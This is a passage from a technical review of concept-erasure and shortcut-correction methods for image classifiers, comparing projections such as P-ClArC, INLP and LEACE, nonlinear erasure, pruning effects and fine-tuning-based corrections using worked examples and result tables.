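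| Lesion | Activations | No edit | Probe's direction removed | LEACE, both classes | Pattern from benign lesions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, band-aid | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Benign, clean | (−3, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Malignant, clean | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Malignant, band-aid | (3, −1) | −1 | −2 | −1.8 | −1 |

The first unit alone detects every band-aid with a margin of 1. Weighting both units equally increases the margin to 1.41, so the probe's direction is (0.71, 0.71). Projecting out this direction puts two of the four lesions on the upper network's decision boundary. It also makes the score depend on the band-aid, which lowers the score by 2 in both classes. Further rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing.

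Kumar and colleagues checked these predictions on a synthetic task and three real ones. One of the real tasks was judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where the shortcut was words like "never". They trained classifiers only on texts with the same value of the concept, so the classifiers couldn't learn the shortcut. A good removal method should not change such a classifier. Instead, INLP eventually reduced accuracy on the synthetic task to 50%, the same as random guessing. It did the same on the contradiction task whenever class and concept were correlated, and accuracy on two tasks using tweets fell below 60%.

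Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In one synthetic version, accuracy began to fall after about seven rounds of removal. By then, changing the concept in the text shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before any removal. The experiment also shows that a fall in accuracy after removing a concept doesn't prove that the classifier relied on it.

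The criticism applies to methods that use a probe to find the concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) distinguishes these from methods such as LEACE, which remove covariance. LEACE needs neither a probe nor repeated rounds, so it can't gradually erase everything. In the table, all four diagnoses remain correct after LEACE.

But LEACE doesn't fully answer the objection, because in the example it also makes a classifier that ignored band-aids depend on them. This happens because the covariance over both classes includes some of the evidence for the class. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters report that SPLICE, which preserves the covariance with the class, tends to keep accuracy higher when class and concept are strongly correlated. But in this example it would only multiply the LEACE scores by about 2.8. The pattern from benign lesions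 is (1, 0), and removing it leaves the classifier unchanged. A closed-form edit therefore avoids Kumar and colleagues' problem only if the direction it removes contains no class evidence, which is why the direction is estimated within one class.

### Recovery by a classifier with several classes

Even if no linear probe can detect an artifact, a linear classifier with more than two classes may reveal it through its predictions. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give an example with four clusters of activations:

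- Artifact samples lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).
- Clean samples lie at (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

If the clusters are equally common, both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the activations linearly guard the artifact. Suppose a classifier has four classes, with the four cluster positions as their weight vectors. For an image at (1, 1), the scores are 2 for its own cluster, −2 for the opposite one and 0 for the others. The classifier always picks the right cluster, which shows whether the image contains the artifact. Each score is linear and has the same average in both groups, but choosing the largest score is nonlinear.

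For a classifier with two classes, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the predicted label can't reveal more about the concept than a linear probe could recover directly. The proof assumes that the models can output only two probabilities. They also generalise the four-cluster example to any data in which several linear boundaries divide the activations into regions, each with or without the concept.

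Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether profession classifiers could still leak gender after a linear method had removed it from BERT's activations for biographies. In experiments with pairs of professions, linear probes predicted gender at most 2 points better than always guessing the more common gender, and ordinary profession classifiers leaked little. But when the researchers trained a classifier specifically to leak gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover it completely.

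This is a worst case, because no one would normally train a classifier to leak the artifact. Still, linear guardedness doesn't guarantee that the predicted class is unrelated to the artifact for ISIC2019, with eight classes, or ImageNet, with 1,000, even when the edit is right before the final layer.

### Nonlinear erasure

To hide an artifact from every possible probe, an edit must give artifact and clean samples the same distribution of activations, not just the same mean.

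Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection that does this. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the difference between the two distributions with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two activation vectors are. With a suitable kernel, the measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD adjusts the projection to reduce this difference while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the concept but also more of the other information in the activations.

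In the four-cluster example, each unit alone is 1 or −1 equally often in both groups, so neither contains any information about the artifact without the other. Dropping either unit is therefore enough to remove the information they carry together, but the edit has to discard half of the dimensions to do so.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks that transform the activations step by step. Each step reduces a kernel measure of dependence on the concept and is designed to preserve other information. Obliviator removed gender and race almost completely and kept more task information than earlier methods at every level of removal. But the original upper network can't use the transformed features, so the method requires training a new classifier.

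An autoencoder could avoid this requirement. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder e to produce features that are independent of the concept, and a decoder d to reconstruct the activations from those features and the concept's label. Decoding with a different label converts the activations:

a′ = d(e(a), "clean")

For a classifier, this conversion would be a nonlinear counterpart of P-ClArC, since the upper network receives activations of the usual form. Simai and colleagues tested it on language models, not on image classifiers with artifacts. In one test, they added only the difference between two decoded versions to the original activations, so that reconstruction errors would not accumulate.

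With BERT, a probe could identify gender from their features about 56% of the time, close to guessing, and a new classifier could identify the profession 74% of the time. At a similar level of removal, profession accuracy with Obliviator's features was 56%, or 61% when Obliviator used profession labels during removal. They prove that erasure is perfect if the reconstruction is perfect and the features are fully independent of the concept. Training on a finite set of examples may not meet either condition.

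### The cost of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the most information that an edit can keep if it removes a concept completely. Let I(a′; a) be the number of bits that the edited activations a′ provide about the original ones, and let H(a | q) be the uncertainty about a that remains when one knows the artifact label q. Because the edit sees only a, and a′ is independent of q,

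I(a′; a) = I(a′; a | q) ≤ H(a | q)

For example, suppose there are four equally likely activation vectors, two with the artifact and two without. They contain two bits of information, and perfect erasure can keep at most one. With a single artifact that is either present or absent, the bound is never more than one bit below the original total.

An edit can keep as much information as the bound allows and still be useless. Suppose the four vectors represent benign and malignant lesions, each with and without a band-aid. One permitted edit gives the same output to "benign, clean" and "malignant, band-aid", and another output to the other two. The output keeps the maximum of one bit and contains no information about the band-aid, but it contains no information about the diagnosis either. This is the same case as the sign-flipping unit. The bound counts all information equally, so reaching it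 doesn't ensure that the edit keeps what the classifier needs.

The bound also cannot be reached unless the two groups have the same distribution up to relabeling the vectors. The theory assumes a finite set of vectors and no overlap between the groups, and applying it to real activations requires estimating their distributions. In tests on synthetic data, LEACE and INLP preserved much of the information but leaked the concept, while two earlier nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost most of the information.

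Erasure does more damage when the artifact is associated with the class. Simai and colleagues assume that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, and acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are otherwise incompatible. After perfect erasure on the band-aid archive, any classifier must label the same share of images malignant with and without band-aids. A classifier that was right about every image without a band-aid would therefore have to mislabel about 1,750 of the 8,973 benign lesions with band-aids as malignant. Removing the artifact only within each class would not force these errors.

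Akbari and colleagues found that removing race reduced accuracy on sentiment more when they made the two concepts more strongly associated in the data used for erasure. The loss was smaller with activations from larger language models, which suggests that some of it comes from how a network represents the two concepts rather than from the concepts themselves.

### When surviving information matters

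If the upper network stays fixed and future images resemble the test images, artifact information that a probe can still find after the edit can harm predictions only if the upper network uses it.

Training the upper network further can change this, because it may learn to use the trace. Refitting the profession classifier undid much of LEACE's benefit, whereas retraining after SHIFT did not restore the shortcut. The outcome probably depends on how easily the new layers can extract the remaining information and how much it improves their performance on the training data. The pasting test is therefore worth repeating after any further training.

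Reusing the activations is riskier still. If a hospital passes them to another group, that group may train a nonlinear classifier on them, or one with many classes, and linear guardedness doesn't protect against either. Activations from layers before the edit still contain all the information about the artifact. For this use, the right test is to check with nonlinear probes whether that information is present in the exact activations the hospital shares.

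Artifact information that is harmless after the edit can also cause a wrong prediction when the artifact changes. Suppose a band-aid originally added 3 to the "benign" score, and the edit reduces this to 0.5. A malignant lesion that scores −1.2 without a band-aid scores −0.7 with one and is still classified correctly. If the effects add up, three band-aids raise the score to 0.3, and the lesion is classified as benign. A band-aid in a new colour might shift the activations in a direction that the edit barely affects. Testing with artifacts that differ in number, size and colour from those used to estimate the direction would reveal such failures before deployment.

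## Why accuracy on clean data falls

P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy in all nine tests that Bareeva and colleagues ran on images of birds and skin lesions. Accuracy can fall for three reasons, which a single accuracy figure doesn't separate. Some answers were right only because of the shortcut and may become wrong once it is removed. The edit may also damage a valid feature, or produce activations that the upper layers never received in training.

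### Answers that depended on the shortcut

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of the images. The network classified 99.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73% accuracy. Removing all four shortcuts perfectly would therefore lower accuracy on that test set by about 26 points without harming any valid feature.

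Predictions on clean samples can also depend on the shortcut, because the absence of an artifact is evidence. In the archive that Nauta and colleagues used, 11% of all lesions were malignant, but 20% of those without a band-aid were. A network that learned this would classify some malignant lesions correctly partly because there was no band-aid. P-ClArC keeps this evidence if the anchor is the mean of the clean samples, since it then treats every image as if it had no band-aid. An anchor averaged over all images weakens the evidence, so the network misclassifies some clean samples that it had classified correctly before.

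An edit can't recover answers that depended on the shortcut if the network never learned the valid feature. According to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), shallow layers contribute mostly to encoding the shortcut, while deep layers contribute mostly to forgetting the valid features. In Alavi's cat-and-dog network, refitting the last layer on images with randomised shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The gap was much smaller (95.7% and 98.2%) for an ImageNet-pretrained network on a bird dataset.

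### How much of the valid signal a projection keeps

Let u be the direction in which valid evidence for a class moves the activations, and v the artifact direction, both of length one. Their cosine is c = uᵀv. Valid evidence of strength t adds tu to the activations, and the projection turns this into t(u − cv). If a linear read-out has its weights along u, the evidence then adds

uᵀ(u − cv)t = (1 − c²)t

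to the score instead of t. The projection keeps 0.64 of the signal at c = 0.6 and 0.19 at c = 0.9. For example, with v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), evidence of strength 5 moves the activations by (3, 4). The projection leaves (0, 4), which adds 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to the score.

Accuracy falls less than these fractions suggest, because the projection also removes noise along v. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, its standard deviation in the score is multiplied by √(1 − c²). The signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by the same factor, which is 0.80 at c = 0.6 and 0.44 at c = 0.9. If the means of two classes lie two standard deviations on either side of the threshold before the edit, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 94.5% at c = 0.6 and to 80.8% at c = 0.9.

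A read-out that relies on the shortcut loses a larger share of its response to valid evidence, because some of that response came through its weight on the shortcut. With weights u + kv, the response is 1 + kc before the edit and 1 − c² after it, whatever the value of k. At k = 1 and c = 0.6, only 40% of the response remains.

All of this assumes that the threshold stays midway between the classes, which depends on the anchor z. For weights along u, the anchor adds the constant c(vᵀz) to every score. Suppose the average benign lesion lies at 2u and the average malignant one at −2u, so their scores are 2 and −2. If only benign lesions have band-aids, the natural anchor is the mean of the clean benign lesions, for which vᵀz = 2c. After the projection, the average scores are

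benign: 2(1 − c²) + 2c² = 2

malignant: −2(1 − c²) + 2c² = 4c² − 2

At c = 0.6, the malignant average is −0.56, which is still classified correctly. The average crosses the threshold when c exceeds 0.71. At c = 0.9 it is +1.24, so the classifier calls the average malignant lesion benign. Moving the threshold to 1.62, midway between the two class averages, would correct this shift but wouldn't restore the lost signal. Label-preserving projections such as SPLICE are designed to prevent that loss.

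### Measured overlap

P-ClArC assumes that clean samples don't vary along the artifact direction. Bareeva and colleagues tested this by computing the component along the pattern CAV in ResNet18 for 500 random clean samples and for all samples with the artifact.

Clean samples varied considerably in the component for the green box, which acts as a backdoor to class 1. Clean class 1 bird images had especially high values, although they contained no box. Resetting the component therefore moved them towards class 0 or across the boundary. This fits the earlier evidence that the projected ResNet18 assigns every image to class 0, and it matches the lesion example with a large c.

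The direction for the box and the directions for real bird features probably overlap in the edited layer, which is the last convolutional one. The box can only trigger class 1 by moving the activations in a direction that raises the score for class 1 relative to class 0, and the features of real class 1 birds must do the same. Two directions can both raise a score and still be perpendicular, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do when both weights are 1, but ordinary training does nothing to make them perpendicular.

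In ISIC2019, clean images with pale skin or white patches had high values for the reflection component. These features may matter for the diagnosis, so resetting the component could remove valid evidence from those images. Bareeva and colleagues also found that the directions of band-aids, skin markers and reflections were not perpendicular to the average activations of the diagnostic classes. This supports the derivation indirectly, since the cosine c compares the artifact with the difference between two classes.

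### Why each further artifact costs more

If the artifact directions are perpendicular to one another and have cosines c₁, c₂ and so on with the valid direction, projecting all of them out keeps the fraction

1 − (c₁² + c₂² + …)

If each removed direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the valid evidence, one direction takes away 9% of that signal and ten take away 90%. Ten random directions in a layer with 512 channels would take away about 2% on average, so the number of directions matters much less than their overlap with valid evidence. In the bird experiment with ten shortcuts, all ten objects appeared with class 0, so their directions probably all overlapped with the evidence for that class. This would help to explain why removing them together did so much damage.

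Removing artifact directions that aren't perpendicular to each other can do more harm together than separately. Suppose the valid direction is (0, 1) and the artifact directions are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44). Removing only the first keeps the whole valid signal, and removing only the second keeps 81% of it. But the two artifact directions span the entire plane, so removing both leaves nothing. Removing an additional direction can never increase the share of the signal that survives.

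### Activations unlike those in training

Bareeva and colleagues attribute the harm from post-hoc edits partly to a shift in the distribution of activations. For example, suppose a layer ends in a ReLU, so its units never output negative values. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), let the clean average along v be 1, and let a clean image have activations (0.5, 4). The image's component along v is 3.5, so the projection subtracts 2.5v to bring that component to the average, which leaves (−1, 2). The upper network never received a negative value from the first unit during training.

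A linear read-out still gives a sensible score for such a value, but a deeper upper network may not, because its units can switch on in combinations that never occurred before.

There is little direct evidence for this loss, since Bareeva and colleagues don't separate it from damage to valid features. The closest comparison is the pruning experiment by Bai and colleagues, where fitting a new decision forest avoided almost all of the drop in accuracy. But simple shifts in the forest's inputs may have caused part of that drop. One could separate the causes by first correcting only the thresholds, then refitting the upper network on data without the shortcut. Any accuracy that only the refit recovers would come from information that the old upper network could no longer use, and any accuracy still missing would be due to the loss of valid information.

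### Removing a feature from ideal data

Removing an invalid feature can reduce accuracy even when the valid features are complete and undamaged, as Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They consider linear regression without noise. The valid features z determine both the target, y = θᵀz, and the spurious feature, s = βᵀz, so s adds no information. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in this setting.

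Suppose θ = (2, 2, 2), β = (1, 2, −2), and the only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2.

- Without s, the smallest weights that fit are (2, 0, 0). The model ignores the second and third features, which the example didn't show.
- With s, the weights are (1, 0, 0) plus a weight of 1 on s. The sum of squares is 2 instead of 4. Because s = βᵀz, this model acts as if its weights were (2, 2, −2).

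The model with s estimates the effect of the second feature exactly but gets the effect of the third badly wrong. Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in the second feature and helps one whose members differ mainly in the third.

Their theorem generalises this. Let Π project onto the directions that occur in the training data, and let M be the covariance of the test data in the remaining directions. The weight on s is w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ), and the difference in mean squared error is

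error with s − error without s = w²βᵀMβ − 2wβᵀMθ

Removing s hurts when this is negative. In the example, with uncorrelated features, that happens if the second feature's variance is more than three times the third's. M differs between groups, so the same removal can help one group and harm another. Khani and Liang also prove that removal isn't guaranteed to help even if the dataset is balanced, so that s and y are unrelated, or if s and y depend on separate features. But if s can take any value in its possible range at test time, the model without s always has the lower worst-case error.

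The experiments tested small neural networks with 1,000 labelled examples. In one task, the network had to name the left of two handwritten digits, and s was the label of the right digit, which matched the left digit's label in 90% of cases. In the other, the network had to detect lipstick in CelebA photographs, and s was whether the person wore earrings. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs.

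| Task and group | Share of images | With s | Without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all | 100% | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Digits, same label | 90% | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Digits, different labels | 10% | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| Lipstick, all | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 |

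Average accuracy fell slightly, but the smallest groups gained a lot. Accuracy fell only in groups where the shortcut gives the right answer, so much of the fall probably comes from answers that had depended on the shortcut. In a third task, detecting toxic comments, removing words such as "gay" lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 on harmless ones.

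These results have limited bearing on post-hoc edits. Khani and Liang trained a new model without s each time, and the gap shrank as they added training data. The networks without s still received the whole image, including the right-hand digit or the earrings, so the experiments removed an extra input but not all information about the feature.

The same example suggests a larger loss for a fixed model. If we keep the weights and reset s to its training value of 1, the model predicts z₁ + 1. For z = (3, 0, 0), both trained models give the correct answer, 6, but the edited model gives 4, because training had moved half of the first feature's effect to s and an edit can't move it back.

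### Shortcuts that replace one another

Khani and Liang also show that removing one shortcut and retraining can increase the weight on another. In one example, two spurious features each have a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2022) found the effect in several correction methods. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car against an urban or rural background, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban from country cars, and the background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of the training images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls, relative to data like the training set, when the background, the object or both don't match the class. Each method uses labels that identify which shortcut to correct.

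| Method | Labels used | Background differs | Object differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Refitted last layer (DFR) | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Refitted last layer (DFR) | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting one shortcut increased the loss from the other in all four cases with incomplete labels. The effect was smaller for DFR, which changes only the last layer. On ImageNet, also with only the last layer retrained, training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's boost to "carton" accuracy from 30 to 36 points. This is weak evidence because the class has only 50 validation images, so a six-point change is three images.

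All these methods involve training, and an edit that keeps the weights fixed can't increase the weight on another shortcut. But Alavi describes a second mechanism that doesn't require such an increase. A shortcut that happens to favor the correct class can offset one that favors a wrong class, and removing the first leaves the second unopposed.

In Alavi's model, each feature adds its log-odds to the score if it agrees with the label and subtracts them if it doesn't. Suppose the bird alone predicts the label 85% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their log-odds are 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20.

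| Image | Score with background | Score without background |
|---|---|---|
| Only the watermark is misleading | 1.73 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 2.47 | 1.73 − 2.20 = −0.47 |
| Both are misleading | 1.73 − 2.94 − 2.20 = −3.41 | 1.73 − 2.20 = −0.47 |

A positive score means a correct prediction. Removing the background raises the score in the worst group but turns correct predictions in the other group into errors. Worst-group accuracy can therefore improve or stay the same while accuracy in another group falls.

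Alavi tested this with a ResNet-50 on bird photographs that had both shortcuts. Training the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training it to ignore the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction, 85.8% with the watermark correction, and 98.2% with both.

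These networks were all retrained, but the mechanism should also apply to edits. In Alavi's model, retraining without one shortcut leaves the remaining weights in the same proportions, so deleting that shortcut's term would give the same predictions as retraining. The experiments don't test this inference from the theory.

Real interactions may be less orderly. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a correction method for transformers, reports interactions between strong and weak shortcuts that are not yet explained. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), notes that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcuts, not that it uses valid features instead. Testing every combination of known artifacts, as Alavi recommends, would at least show when a model starts relying on one artifact in place of another.

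### Uneven harm from pruning

Pruning a network to make it smaller can also reduce accuracy more on some classes than on others. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. For each ImageNet class, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the average change across all classes.

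| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

At the 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would differ significantly by chance, so the result for 30% is barely notable, but the other results are clear. The average loss among classes that did worse was also much larger than the average gain among those that did better.

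Hooker and colleagues then looked at images for which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned ones. These images were hard even for the unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly. In a study with 85 people, 44% of such images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of other images. But 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so not every changed prediction is a real error.

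Unlike switching off a few artifact units, this pruning removes individual weights, up to 90% of them, gradually during training, so the network can adapt. Hooker and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores the weights less precisely and requires no further training. The strictest version lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, but accuracy on 119 classes changed by significantly more or less than average. Uneven harm can therefore occur without retraining, though it was much milder than with pruning.

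*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) offers an explanation that should also apply to post-hoc edits. Pruning harms accuracy less for groups far from the decision boundary and more for groups whose loss has high curvature with respect to the weights. Similarly, if a small edit lowers every score by 0.5, an image with a score of 3 is still classified correctly, but one with a score of 0.3 isn't. The images harmed by a projection needn't be rare, because the harm also depends on how much their valid features overlap with the artifact direction.

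Later work tries to limit bias through the choice of what to prune. *Less Is More?* (2025) prunes language models after training in a way intended to maintain or improve fairness when they summarise opinions. It removes parameters with low activations but high gradients, whereas ordinary methods remove parameters when either value is low. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) cites several studies in which pruned networks did worse on underrepresented or complex classes, but it also uses pruning to look for less biased subnetworks inside ordinary trained models. Its search includes loss balancing and a form of adversarial training, so it does more than switch units off.

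## How the edits compare with fine-tuning

Refitting the upper network after an edit can recover information that it couldn't use before. Training alone can also correct a network. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of P-ClArC with four corrections that rely on training. Neither of them developed P-ClArC, so their comparison is more independent than the others available. But Bender led the 2023 paper that introduced one of the four corrections, counterfactual knowledge distillation, and Anders, who led the work on P-ClArC, co-authored that paper.

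### The rival corrections

Two of the rivals are familiar: deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits the final layer on a balanced set, and Group DRO, which here retrains all the weights with a focus on the worst groups. The other two work as follows:

- **RR-ClArC** ("right reason" ClArC) fine-tunes the upper network with an extra penalty, λ(vᵀ∇f)². The gradient ∇f shows how a class score changes with the activations, so the penalty teaches the network not to respond to changes along the artifact direction v.
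- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** alters training images until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If only the shortcut has, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from scratch for each of nine dataset versions. Eight versions had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images, so two of the four groups each contained 1% of the data. In the asymmetric versions, half of one class had the shortcut but only 2% of the other did, so one group contained 1% of the data.

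Two of the datasets are new here. Squares consists of artificial images of a small red square. The class depends on the square's brightness, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Follicles contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and follicle size is a natural shortcut. Its smallest group is about 8% of the data.

The table shows the average group accuracy in per cent, which is the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. All the methods that need artifact labels used the true labels.

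| Dataset | No correction | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
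| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 |

P-ClArC gained 10.6 points on average, compared with 4.2 for DFR, 6.6 for Group DRO, 14.3 for RR-ClArC and 19.4 for CFKD. P-ClArC and Group DRO improved on every dataset, while the other two explanation-based methods, RR-ClArC and CFKD, each failed to improve on at least one. Much of P-ClArC's lead over Group DRO comes from the two versions of Squares. Without them, P-ClArC gained 7.2 points on average and Group DRO 5.8.

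With one network per dataset, small differences mean little. On asymmetric Camelyon17, for example, DFR, P-ClArC and Group DRO are practically tied.

### The part played by fine-tuning

Delzer and Bender obtained these P-ClArC scores by applying the projection and then fine-tuning the layers that follow it for up to 25 epochs. They report no result for the projection alone. They explain that fine-tuning is unnecessary in the case P-ClArC was designed for, where only one class contains the artifact, because the biased network already classifies clean samples correctly. In their datasets, however, the shortcut occurs in both classes.

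On symmetric Squares, fine-tuning must account for nearly all of the gain. The uncorrected network classified almost every image correctly in the two large groups and incorrectly in the two small ones, so it was using the background rather than the square. Holding the background component fixed would alone remove almost all the information this network relied on, and average group accuracy would stay near 50%. To reach 78.6%, the upper network had to learn to use the square.

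The projection was probably still necessary. The uncorrected network already classified all of its training images correctly, so further ordinary training on them would have done little to reduce its reliance on the background. The projection blocked the shortcut, and fine-tuning then trained the network to use other features. The layers before the projection have to stay frozen during fine-tuning, or they may learn to encode the shortcut in a new direction.

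On Squares, the projection worked best directly after the first convolutional layer, so fine-tuning covered almost the whole network. This makes the method closer to retraining than to the edits in the original P-ClArC experiments.

### Worst-group accuracy and the choice of settings

P-ClArC's advantage over Group DRO does not extend to worst-group accuracy. Averaged over the nine datasets, worst-group accuracy was 22.3% without a correction, 35.8% with DFR, 47.9% with P-ClArC, 48.4% with Group DRO, 60.5% with RR-ClArC and 63.4% with CFKD. On asymmetric CelebA Smiling, P-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy only from 1.0% to 14.3%, while CFKD raised it to 84.4%.

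With automatic artifact labels, P-ClArC still raised average group accuracy on all five datasets for which Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels. But on asymmetric Camelyon17, the average rose from 75.4% to 76.5% while worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.2%. With true labels, worst-group accuracy had reached 65.3%. About a third of the automatic labels for healthy tissue were wrong, which may explain the difference. Group DRO and RR-ClArC also lowered worst-group accuracy in this test, while DFR raised it to 57.5%.

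Choosing the settings was another source of error, because most validation sets had only two images in each of the smallest groups. On Follicles, a filter CAV had the best validation accuracy, so P-ClArC used one and scored 76.6%. A pattern CAV with otherwise identical settings would have scored 81.1%, above both Group DRO and RR-ClArC. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, projecting after the first layer worked best on the validation images, although the sixth layer was best on the test images.

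RR-ClArC was even more sensitive. With automatic labels on symmetric CelebA Smiling, the chosen version scored 57.0%, but another of the 20 best candidates would have done about as well as the version with true labels, which scored 68.7%.

The comparison also put DFR at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend refitting the layer on images the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender used training images so that every method had the same data. For most datasets, that meant 32 images, which the network usually already classified perfectly, so DFR could learn little from them. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR came second. DFR should therefore perform better than its average suggests when a few hundred unseen images are available from every group.

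Unlike the other methods, CFKD had a teacher, a second network trained on data with groups of equal size, which stood in for a human expert. CFKD still did not improve results on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why. The altered tissue images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the diagnosis should have changed.

### Projection without later training

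The developers' comparisons come closer to testing the edit by itself. Dreyer and colleagues introduced RR-ClArC in 2023 and compared it with P-ClArC in three networks. They fine-tuned every network for ten epochs, including the uncorrected one. For P-ClArC, they used ordinary fine-tuning and inserted the projection afterwards. Both methods used pattern CAVs from the last convolutional layer.

The artifacts were increased brightness in hand radiographs (Bone Age), a message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values in ISIC2019, and a timestamp in ImageNet. In CelebA, the network had learned to treat a shirt collar as evidence against blond hair. The CelebA artifact test set contained only photographs with collars. In the other datasets' artifact test sets, every image had the artifact added. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then artifact accuracy, in per cent.

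| Network and data | No correction | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Bone Age | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| VGG16, ISIC2019 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| VGG16, CelebA | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| ResNet18, Bone Age | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| ResNet18, ISIC2019 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
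| ResNet18, ImageNet | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ResNet18, CelebA | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC2019 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CelebA | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

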